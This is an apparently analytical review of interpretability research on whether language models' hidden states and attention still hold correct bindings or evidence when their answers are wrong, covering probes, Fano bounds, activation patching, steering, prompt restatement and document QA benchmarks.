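Fano's inequality converts an error rate $\varepsilon$ into a minimum for the used information. After seeing $Y$, an observer may still be unsure whether it is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other $M-1$ candidates is correct. These two uncertainties are the most that can remain:

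$$I(V;Y) \ \ge\ \ln M + \varepsilon \ln \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln(M-1)$$

In the two-key task at 256 tokens, the correct value had the highest logit among the candidates on 25.5% of prompts, so $\varepsilon = 0.745$. The minimum is 3.912 − 0.568 − 2.899 = 0.445 nats, which the paper gives as 0.45. The same formula with the probe's 73.9% accuracy gives 3.912 − 0.574 − 1.016 = 2.32 nats.

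The second figure is only a proxy, as Karim and colleagues say, because it covers only the model's errors. The correct values are equally likely across all prompts, but the model may fail more often on some words than others. If its errors involved only ten equally common words, the uncertainty before probing would be $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats, so the probe could not supply 2.32. The first figure covers all prompts, so the difference between the two figures does not measure unused information.

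The first figure is a minimum derived from Fano's inequality, so it cannot show that the model used little information. Suppose a model always answered with the word after the correct one on a fixed circular list of candidates. It would be wrong every time, and the minimum would be close to zero, but anyone with the list could work out the correct value from its answer. Showing that the model used little information would require an estimate from the full table of correct values against answers, which has 2,500 cells, too many for 800 prompts.

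The paper argues that available information shrinks by some factor with each step between the value and the question. This would be true if the information had to pass through every filler token in turn, but attention gives the last token direct access to the original value.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. It also reports no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. Since the prompt determines the correct value, the exact state determines it too. In exact arithmetic, the state therefore contains 3.91 nats of information about the correct value at any distance, whether the model answers correctly or not.

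In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made a similar point about probing in general. Under a mild assumption, a model's representations contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, so it is more useful for researchers to ask how easily that information can be extracted. The falling probe accuracies in the two tasks measure how much a linear classifier can extract with limited training data.

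### Patching attention and MLP outputs

To find where the errors arise, Karim and colleagues ran about 160 pairs of prompts per model with 256 filler tokens. Both prompts in a pair had the same keys and values in the same places, but one had random filler and the other had filler that repeated the competitor, which led the model to choose a wrong candidate.

The researchers patched one component at a time, either a layer's attention heads or its MLP (the part that processes each token's vector separately), from the successful run into the failing run. They then measured how much of the difference between the runs each patch closed, using the correct value's logit minus the competitor's.

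Copying late attention outputs usually reduced the difference. Copying layer 33's attention output in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reduced it by 18%, and copying layer 25's in Gemma-2-2b-it reduced it by 36%. This suggests that the repeated competitor changes what late attention heads retrieve. Copying the final MLP output increased the difference by 20% in Qwen and 19% in Gemma, but reduced it by 7% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

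Karim and colleagues conclude that late MLPs corrupt the binding, but the negative figures do not support this well. If the failing run's MLP had caused the error, replacing its output with the successful run's should have helped, but the figures show that the replacement was worse for the correct value than the original.

Such overwriting may still happen in other tasks. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that models asked to count repeated words encode the correct count, but that an MLP block at 85 to 93% of the network's depth replaces it with a fixed wrong answer.

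Karim and colleagues have more direct evidence about single attention heads in Gemma-2-2b-it. Switching off one head in layer 25 during failing runs of the reassigned-key task raised the correct value's margin over its competitor by 0.51 logits, while switching off a head in layer 22 lowered it by 0.32. Because these tests change only the failing run, they show that the layer 25 head contributes to the error and the layer 22 head reduces it.

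### Restating the answer

The paper's largest improvement comes from changing the prompt. Karim and colleagues inserted a short statement of the correct binding every 128 tokens in the filler before the question, a method they call checkpointing. In the two-key task with 1,024 filler tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Without restatement | With restatement |
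|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two keys | 1,024 | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reassigned key | 1,024 | 0.0% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Two keys | 2,048 | 0.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Reassigned key | 2,048 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | Reassigned key | 1,024 | 44.0% | 96.8% |

The recoveries show that the models can follow the question's format and copy a value stated nearby, but not that the hidden state contained the value before the restatement. A model that had lost all trace of "apple" would also recover if the prompt repeated `KEY1 = [apple]` shortly before the question. At 1,024 tokens, the restatements also add around eight copies of the correct value, which offset the competitor's repetitions.

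The researchers planned two controls, one with irrelevant statements in the same format and one that restates the competing value, but report results for neither. A test with larger models suggests that restating a binding does more than shorten the distance. In this test, Gemma-2-9b-it answered multiple-choice questions about bindings in a set of notes. With no filler, restating the binding in the prompt raised its accuracy from 33% to 100%. Without restatement, its accuracy increased with distance, to 82% at 2,048 tokens.

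Ravulapalli and colleagues ran a more informative version on six models. They used a probe to decode the binding from the model's own hidden state, without giving the probe the correct answer for that prompt, and then restated that binding. Accuracy rose by 20.5 points on average, while restating a wrong binding in the same format lowered it by 9.6, so the content of the restatement mattered.

It is hard to explain why DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved from 28% to 69% when, in their main experiment, the probe was right on only 14% of that model's wrong answers. They did not keep per-prompt records, which could have shown where the extra correct answers came from.

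## Sixteen models tested with changed queries and with steering

In Ravulapalli and colleagues' binding task, the correct answer can be anywhere in the list, whereas in Karim and colleagues' prompts it was always the value stated first. Each prompt pairs eight names with eight tasks, in lines such as `Maria: paint`, followed by 64 random tokens and a query such as `The task for Maria is:`, with the name chosen at random from the eight. The researchers draw new pairs for every prompt, so a model can't answer from memory or guess a task from the name.

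The answer to every task is a single token from a fixed pool. Ravulapalli and Chadha, who use the same task in their follow-up, give the pool size as 25. The model's answer is the pool word with the highest logit, and the probe chooses from the same pool. This makes the comparison fairer than in the key-value test, where the probe picked one of eleven positions while the model had to write out a long identifier.

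These prompts are only about a hundred tokens long, so the errors come from failing to keep eight bindings apart, not from the length of the input. Earlier work on how models bind names to attributes suggests why they fail. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models add a shared marker, called a binding ID, to the hidden states of a name and its attribute. Switching the markers of two names also switched the model's answers.

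The lookup becomes less precise with more pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of twenty groups and found that models look up the first and last groups mainly by position. In the middle of the list, the position signal is spread over neighbouring groups, and models rely more on other signals, such as the name in the query. A list of eight may be long enough for small models to confuse neighbours.

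### The probe on wrong answers

For each of 16 models, Ravulapalli and colleagues ran 600 prompts and split them into three sets of 200. They trained a probe for each layer on the first set, used the second to choose a layer, and measured accuracy on the third. They repeated this with three random seeds. The table gives averages over the seeds, and its last column is for the changed-query control described below.

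| Model | Model's answer right | Probe right on model's errors | Probe right after changed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.9% | not reported | 97.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 94.3% | not reported | 93.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68.7% | 51.9% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 27.6% | 51.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 53.5% | 65.3% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.7% | 33.9% | 54.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 37.4% | 52.9% | 66.2% |
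| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6% | 21.8% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27.3% | 13.8% | 21.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 25.9% | 63.9% | 71.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23.0% | 33.7% | 37.9% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 22.9% | 15.0% | 23.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 22.6% | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 20.4% | 29.5% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.3% | 8.6% | 15.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 10.9% | 7.7% | 10.9% |

The two most accurate models made too few errors to measure error-conditioned probe accuracy. For the other 14, its median is 29% and its mean is 32.1%. A probe that detected only which eight tasks are in the prompt would be right 12.5% of the time. The mean is 19.6 points above this baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.1 to 29.6 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the researchers treated the 14 models as independent samples although nine belong to the Pythia and Qwen families.

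The baseline should be slightly higher for a probe that can also rule out the model's wrong choice. If that choice is one of the eight listed tasks, seven remain, and a random guess among them is right 1/7 of the time, or 14.3%. If the model names a task that is not in the list, all eight remain. With $s$ as the share of errors that name a listed task, the stricter baseline is

$$\frac{s}{7} + \frac{1-s}{8}$$

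which always lies between 12.5% and 14.3%. Even against the upper figure, the average margin is still 17.8 points. Eleven of the 14 models exceed it, though OLMoE-1B-7B does so by less than one point, which is within sampling error.

A trained probe with no information about the binding could also do worse than these baselines. Most models are right more than one time in eight, so a probe that can't decode the binding can still beat chance in training by copying the model's choice, but it would then score zero on the model's errors. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-410M fall below 12.5%. Another possible reason is that their probes don't reliably detect which words are in the prompt, since a blind guess from the pool of 25 is right only 4% of the time.

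Neither a model's size nor its output accuracy predicts well how often the probe recovers the right task when the model answers wrongly. Pythia-1.4B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B answer correctly about equally often, but the probe recovers the right task on 64% of Pythia's errors and 14% of DeepSeek's. Within the Pythia family, this percentage rises with size up to 1.4 billion parameters and then falls.

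Some of these differences may come from the probes rather than the models. Each word is the right answer in only about eight training prompts, as in Karim and colleagues' test. In a separate implementation with six bindings, Ravulapalli and Chadha decoded the right task on 95% of Pythia-1.4B's errors. The low scores therefore do not show that the binding is missing from the hidden state.

### Changing only the name in the query

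A probe could beat chance by detecting which tasks are in the prompt, or by favouring the most recent one. The changed-query control separates these shortcuts from a binding between a name and a task. It works as follows:

1. Take a prompt with its eight pairs, its filler and a query about one name, for instance Maria.
2. Replace the name in the query with another from the list, for instance Tom, and leave everything else as it was.
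3. Run the model again and apply the same probe, without retraining, to the new hidden state at the last token.
4. Count the probe as right only if it now predicts Tom's task.

Both prompts contain the same tasks in the same order, so a probe that always picked the last task would make the same prediction for Maria and for Tom. If the researchers asked about all eight names, that prediction would be right exactly once, so the baseline is again 12.5%. The same reasoning rules out a preference for the first task.

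Across all 16 models, the probes were right on 49.6% of the changed queries, 37.1 points above the baseline. This is strong evidence that the probes decode something specific to the queried name. But the average includes both prompts the models answer correctly and prompts they get wrong, which is why Qwen2.5-14B can score 98% with hardly any errors. The 37.1-point margin therefore isn't directly comparable with the 19.6-point margin on errors.

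The inequality from the key-value test gives a lower limit for the errors alone. The queried names are random, so a model should answer the changed queries about as accurately as the original ones. Pythia-1.4B answers 25.9% correctly, and its probe is right on 71.4%. Even if the probe was right on every query that the model answered correctly, it must also have been right on at least

$$\frac{0.714 - 0.259}{1 - 0.259} = 61\%$$

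of the model's errors. The same calculation gives 47% for OPT-1.3B, 46% for Pythia-2.8B and between 17% and 19% for OLMo-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-Neo-1.3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. These seven limits all exceed the stricter 14.3% baseline. The limits for Pythia-1B (10%) and OLMoE-1B-7B (1%) are below it. For the other seven models, success on prompts that the model also got right could account for the whole control result.

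### Detecting errors by disagreement

If a probe is sometimes right when the model is wrong, disagreement between them may indicate an error. Ravulapalli and colleagues built a score whose sign depends on whether the probe and the model choose the same task. For example, a strong probe preference for "paint" is evidence that the model is right if it answers "paint" and wrong if it answers "sweep".

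They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right answer. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. They then compared the disagreement score with three measures that need only the model's output:

| Output measure | How the researchers compute it | Average AUROC gain of disagreement score | 95% interval |
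|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Gap between the two highest logits in the pool | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Self-consistency | Share of 16 sampled answers that are the most common one | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy | Spread of the model's probabilities over the pool | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

Entropy is $-\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the model's probability for task $v$. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one task and rises as the probability spreads over more tasks. The interval for entropy includes zero, so the disagreement score has no demonstrated advantage over entropy, the best output measure.

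Self-consistency is a weak baseline here because each answer is a single token. Its 16 samples come from the same probabilities that entropy is calculated from directly, so sampling mostly adds noise. Self-consistency makes more sense for long answers, which have too many possible replies to list with their probabilities.

The advantage also depends on how well the probe works. The disagreement score outperformed entropy by 0.18 to 0.21 on Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and OPT-1.3B, the models with the highest error-conditioned probe accuracy. It underperformed entropy by 0.11 to 0.14 on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-410M, the models with the lowest.

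Without the comparison, the probe's confidence was no better than the model's own at detecting errors, with an average difference of 0.003 in AUROC. A confident probe can agree or disagree with the model, so its confidence alone gives little information about errors. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found a similar weakness in probes they trained to detect wrong answers to trivia questions. In the five largest of their seven models, the model's confidence in its output detected wrong answers better than the probe did.

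Ravulapalli and colleagues trained the probe on prompts with known answers but did not train the output measures, which gives the probe an advantage. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, removed this advantage by training a detector on many output signals and then adding hidden states. In their main comparison, the hidden states raised AUROC by 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, and by less than 0.005 on a recall task where the output signals were already almost sufficient. The binding study has no equivalent comparison, so part of the probe's gain over confidence may come from training rather than from information that the output doesn't contain.

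Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested whether a frozen probe would still help on changed prompts. In all six models, the disagreement score still did better than confidence when they changed only the words, the filler, or the number of bindings and distractors. When they made two changes at once, it did worse than confidence for OLMoE-1B-7B but still did better for the other five.

### Steering towards the decoded task

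If the hidden state encodes the right task, moving it towards that task might correct the answer. The researchers first let the model answer normally and apply the probe at one layer. If the probe and the model disagree, they change the last token's hidden state at that layer and rerun the remaining layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert\, u_{m \to p}$$

Here $m$ is the task the model chose, $p$ is the task the probe decoded, and $u_{m \to p}$ is a unit vector pointing from $m$ towards $p$. The researchers derive this vector from the training prompts, and they leave the state unchanged when $m = p$. The procedure therefore never uses the correct answer for the prompt being repaired.

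The main results use $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes the added vector half as long as the hidden state. This is a large change. When the two are perpendicular, adding the vector turns the state by about 27 degrees.

The steering prompts are also harder, with six pairs and 256 tokens of filler that resembles code. The researchers used 1,200 prompts per model and tested on 400 of them. They compared steering towards the probe's choice with adding a random vector of the same length, and with steering towards the correct task:

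| Model | Right before | Right after | Errors repaired | Right answers kept | Errors repaired, random vector | Errors repaired, correct task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% | 5% | 94% |
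| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% | 2% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% | 18% | 100% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 points (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). Most of that average comes from Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, which gained 36 points on average, while the other five models gained between 0.7 and 11.2. Qwen2.5-14B answered only about three more prompts correctly out of 400.

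The random vectors repaired few errors, so a disturbance of the same size does not alone explain the gains. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering towards the correct task repaired 94% of errors, while steering towards the probe's choice repaired 31%, so the main obstacle there is that the probe often picks the wrong task. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, steering towards the correct task repaired only 18%, so a better probe would have helped little at that layer.

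Steering also makes some right answers wrong. If $g$ is the share of answers that were right before steering, $k$ the share of those that stay right and $r$ the share of errors corrected, accuracy after steering is $gk + (1-g)r$. For Qwen2.5-1.5B this is 0.32 × 0.64 + 0.68 × 0.31, or 41.6%, which matches the table apart from rounding. On 400 prompts, steering corrected about 84 of this model's errors and introduced about 46. In Qwen2.5-14B it introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

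Stronger steering didn't solve this. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 increased Pythia-6.9B's gain from 37.0 to 40.2 points but reduced Qwen2.5-7B's from 11.2 to 5.0, because more of Qwen's right answers changed. Across random seeds, Qwen2.5-7B's gain ranged from 3.3 to 13.2 points, while Pythia-1.4B's stayed between 40.0 and 43.2.

If steering always succeeded, the model would give the same answer as the probe, so someone who only wanted the right task could read it from the probe without steering. Steering is more useful as a causal test, because it shows that the later layers turn a change in the decoded direction into a different answer. The test is most informative when many layers remain after the steered one, as in Pythia-1.4B, where the researchers steered at layer 12 of 24.

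Another control used the correct answer and added the difference between two words' output vectors at the final block, which repaired 99% to 100% of errors in every model. This result is less informative because a change so near the output raises one word's logit almost directly, whether or not the model had encoded the binding. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct was steered at layer 30 of 32, so its result may partly reflect the same effect.

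The gains do not show why the unsteered models failed. One possible explanation is that the output is less sensitive to the binding direction when the model answers wrongly. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this with the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in a hidden state affect the output. They found no drop in sensitivity on wrong answers, which rules out this explanation, and they do not propose an alternative.

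Steering did not help on four models when the researchers fixed the layer instead of choosing it for each model. Steering has also done poorly on other tasks. Roy and colleagues corrected none of the wrong trivia answers in seven models, and Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, corrected at most a minority of missed medical emergencies. Even in the Pythia family, Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found no effect from steering along the probe's own direction in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage.

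Ravulapalli and colleagues choose a new target for each prompt, whereas Roy and colleagues and Basu and colleagues push every prompt along one direction meant to represent correctness. A prompt about Maria may need a push from "sweep" to "paint", and a single direction cannot represent all such changes. The choice of direction matters even for simple concepts. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models on truthfulness and sentiment using the same formula, with the size of the push proportional to the length of the hidden state. The direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best changed the output. The best steering direction was closer to the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. A failed push along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot use the information.

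### Restating the decoded task

Restating the decoded binding in the prompt produced an average gain of 20.5 points (95% interval 7.6 to 33.0). Like steering, it can hurt a model that is already accurate. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct fell from 94.1% to 88.8%, and it got worse with all three seeds. Restating the binding only when the disagreement score flagged a likely error made the drop smaller, leaving the model at 91.4%. The same restriction raised OLMo-2-7B from 82.0% to 85.9%, but it lowered Pythia-6.9B from 61.7% to 56.6%, probably because the score missed errors that a restatement would have corrected.

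DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's rise from 28% to 69% still does not fit the other results. If its probe had been right on every correct answer and on 14% of the errors, as in the main experiment, at most 38% of the restated bindings would have been correct. A more accurate probe in the restatement run is the likelier explanation, since restating a wrong task slightly lowered this model's accuracy. That run used layer 26, and the main experiment used layers 29 and 30.

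### Bindings that change

In the main task, each name keeps the same task throughout the prompt. The researchers also tried prompts where a later instruction overwrote a binding, or where a binding held only within a stated part of the text. On Pythia-1.4B's errors, the probe was right 30.7% of the time with overwritten bindings and 28.4% with restricted bindings, both close to the baseline for those prompts. Explaining the overwriting rule in the prompt didn't help the model, whose accuracy was 22.1% with the explanation and 24.9% without it.

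This limits how far the main result applies to practical work. A coding assistant, for example, must track variables whose values change and names that have meaning only inside one function. Ravulapalli and colleagues limit their claims to the synthetic task and propose testing an agent that reads a symbol in a program and then edits it incorrectly.

Fifteen of the 16 models are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The only instruction-tuned model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, and the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, made too few errors for an error-conditioned figure. Ravulapalli and Chadha report 73% for the larger gpt-oss-20B, but they have not released the code that produced this figure.

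## Questions over real documents: evidence attended to or cited, answer wrong

Open-ended questions about real documents have no fixed list of answers for a probe to choose from, so researchers look for other signs that a model found the evidence, such as its attention weights or the passages it quotes or cites.

### Attention as a guide to location

Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, locate evidence sentences without training a probe. They give the model a passage and a question, and record the attention weights at the last token of the prompt. Each sentence $i$ gets the score

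$$e_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \; \frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{j \in T_i} \; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_j^{(\ell,h)}$$

where $a_j^{(\ell,h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $j$, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, $T_i$ is the set of tokens in the sentence, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the deeper half of the layers. The score is therefore the average attention per token. The method selects every sentence that scores at least half as much as the top one.

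The deeper half of the layers works better than the shallower half. In Llama-3.1-8B, an evidence sentence outscored another sentence from the input 92% of the time with the deeper half and 70% with the shallower half. Liu and colleagues used the same half and the same threshold for all six models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. Unlike a probe, the method has no trained weights that could fit the labels.

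These figures come from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Its annotators marked the sentences that support each answer, and the researchers used those marks as evidence labels. For three other datasets, they counted any sentence containing a correct answer as evidence, which they admit is not rigorous. For example, if the answer is Adelaide, a sentence about the football club Adelaide City would also count.

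Liu and colleagues then compared right and wrong answers on HotpotQA. They divided the average attention to evidence tokens by the average for all tokens in the passage, so 100% means no preference for the evidence. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the deeper layers gave the evidence far more attention than the other sentences, even when the answer was wrong. The paper plots the curves but doesn't list the values.

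Each curve is an average over many wrong answers, so it does not show that the model attended to the evidence every time. Suppose relative attention is 400% on 70 of 100 wrong answers and 50% on the other 30. The average is 295%, although the model gave the evidence less attention than ordinary text in 30 cases. The measure also pools all the evidence sentences for a question. If one sentence gets 700% and an equally long one gets 100%, the average is 400%, which hides the lower attention to the second sentence even if the model needed it to answer.

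As with the key-value test, the 92% figure gives a rough lower limit on how well attention ranks the evidence when the answer is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B answered 58.9% of HotpotQA questions correctly. If the 92% is an average over questions, then even with a perfect ranking on every right answer, the average on wrong answers would have to be about (91.6 − 58.9)/41.1, or 80%. Attention therefore probably favours the evidence on most wrong answers, but a direct count would be better, such as the share of wrong answers in which every supporting sentence passes the threshold.

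Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) come closer to this in *MMLongCite* by sorting individual answers. They gave vision-language models inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, made up of images, text or video frames, and asked for answers with citations. They then grouped the answers by citation quality and by how much of the evidence had received high attention. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored well when both were high, but only 39 out of 100 for correctness when attention to the evidence was high and the citations were poor. It therefore gave some wrong answers despite high attention to the evidence.

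### Highlighting the selected sentences

Liu and colleagues use the scores to improve answers. They put text markers around the selected sentences, add an instruction to read the marked sentences carefully, and run the model again.

One HotpotQA question asks which South Australian city has the suburb that cricketer Walter Giffen came from. The passage states that Giffen was born in Norwood and, in a separate sentence, that Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide. Asked directly, the model answered "Norwood", which is only the first step. After the method marked the sentence about Norwood, the model answered "Adelaide".

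If the sentence about Giffen scored 0.010, the sentence about Norwood 0.006 and all others at most 0.003, the threshold would be 0.005 and the method would mark the first two. The scores come from the same prompt that led to the wrong answer, so to be marked, the Norwood sentence must already have received at least half as much attention per token as the top-scoring one. The model therefore attended to the second fact, which the paper describes as overlooked, and still gave the intermediate answer.

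The researchers compared their method with two others. One highlights the whole passage. The other asks the model to copy out the supporting sentences, then highlights those. The table gives the share of HotpotQA questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Direct question | Whole passage highlighted | Model's own quotes highlighted | Sentences chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 60.7% | 66.3% | 68.5% |
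| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.8% | 71.3% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.4% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 74.3% |
| Mistral-12B | 59.2% | 59.8% | 62.8% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 73.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, at 9.6 points, while the other models gained between 1.5 and 4.4 points. The larger model gained less in the Llama and Qwen families but slightly more in the Mistral family. The paper calls this measure exact match, but some models score higher on it than on word overlap with the correct answer, which is impossible under a strict definition. The measure probably counts any reply that contains the answer as correct.

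Quoting alone gave Llama-3.1-8B 7.4 of the 9.6 points, so this model could often point out the evidence when asked. Across all datasets and measures, choosing sentences by attention did better than quoting in 40 of 48 comparisons. It was also faster, taking 0.26 seconds per question for Llama-3.1-8B instead of 1.67. But the better results don't prove that attention finds the evidence more accurately. The researchers could highlight a quote only if it matched the passage word for word, so small copying errors may have kept some quoted evidence from being highlighted.

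Some of the benefit may also come from highlighting itself, whichever sentences are chosen. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers chose sentences using only the first quarter of the layers, whose scores ranked evidence above other text just 59% of the time. The model still answered 61.9% of questions correctly, compared with 64.9% when they used the deeper half. The paper reports no accuracy without highlighting for this comparison, and it doesn't test randomly chosen sentences, which would be the natural control.

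The passages are also short, about 230 to 1,000 words in the printed examples, so the errors have little to do with input length. When the researchers made the passages about 15 times as long by adding related but unhelpful Wikipedia text, the method usually marked less than 10% of the text and still improved the answers. But even with the highlighting, accuracy remained well below its level on the short passages.

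### Correct recitation, wrong answer

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested recitation over much longer inputs. They put the material needed to solve a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. The model had to solve the problem in one run and recite the material and question word for word in another. Any difference from the original counted as a recitation failure.

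| Model | Task | Recited exactly, no filler | Recited exactly, 30,000 tokens | Answer right, no filler | Answer right, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sum of three variables | 100.0% | 83.0% | 96.0% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | 99.1% | 89.0% | 87.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple-choice exam | 97.0% | 97.0% | 63.2% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | 100.0% | 89.2% | 57.3% | 9.7% |
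| Mistral-7B | Sum of three variables | 100.0% | 99.0% | 68.0% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | School mathematics | 95.3% | 84.6% | 70.6% | 36.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Multiple-choice exam | 97.4% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 33.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Programming | 81.5% | 91.0% | 34.8% | 0.0% |

The gap between reproducing the text and answering correctly is largest for Mistral-7B on a task that lists the values of 50 variables and requires the sum of three of them. With 30,000 tokens of filler, the model reproduced the list and the question exactly in 99% of cases but gave the right sum in only 2%. On at least 97% of the problems, it therefore reproduced the text correctly in one run and answered wrongly in the other. Its error rate was 32% without filler, so length accounts for 66 percentage points of the 98% error rate with filler.

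Recitation is an easier way to find text than it appears, because the prompt ends with the heading "Problem Description", which also appears directly above the material in the input. The model can copy whatever follows that heading without working out what the question needs, and it can recite all 50 values without choosing the right three. The result shows that the text was still accessible, but it does not show that the model had selected the relevant values when it tried to add them.

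To find out whether distracting text caused the errors, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with spaces, and in another test blocked all attention to the filler so that it could not dilute attention to the material. In the second test, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the sums still fell from 97% to 47% at 30,000 tokens. When they put 30,000 spaces before the material and left the question right after it, accuracy fell from 97% to 77%, so the distance between the material and the question is not the whole explanation. They suspect a bias towards the token positions that were common in training.

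Accuracy recovered when the model received its own recitation in a new, short prompt. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The recited text was good enough for the model to solve many problems it had failed in the long prompt.

Larger models were less affected. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right with up to 30,000 spaces between the material and the question. Du and colleagues did not test whether closed models could recite the material, because those models sometimes refused when inputs were long.

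### Right page, wrong value

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares proprietary models by the pages they cite. The benchmark has 15,000 human-written questions about charts, tables and complex layouts in 5,859 real PDF files. Annotators recorded the pages that support each answer, called the target pages. The researchers tested nine models on 1,452 of the questions and gave them page images in three ways: the target pages alone, the three pages that a search system ranked highest, or the whole document in batches. The table shows the seven proprietary models.

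| Model | No document | Target pages only | Top three search results | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.5% | 64.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 78.9% |
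| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |

Search results can lower accuracy because they lack a target page, or because the model reads the target page less well when other pages are present. To separate these causes, Sourati and colleagues looked at questions about tables and layouts where the three search results included every target page. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9 points lower with the search results than with only the target pages (95% interval 21.8 to 30.2), and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower (16.5 to 23.4). The two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower.

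In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but extracted the wrong value from it. With one target page among three, a random citation would be right a third of the time, so the models had usually identified the page. About 85% of the table and layout questions have a single target page, so two extra pages were typically enough to cause the drop. Because these inputs are short and the search system found the extra pages relevant to the question, similar content is a likelier cause than length.

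The researchers used the same prompt and image resolution in both conditions. The gap also disappeared on chart questions, which use one-page documents and so give the model the same page either way. Differences in search systems are unlikely to explain Gemini's losses. The Gemini models received their pages from a different search system than the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 used the same system as Gemini and lost only 4.7 and 3.9 points across all questions, compared with Gemini's 18.7 and 14.6.

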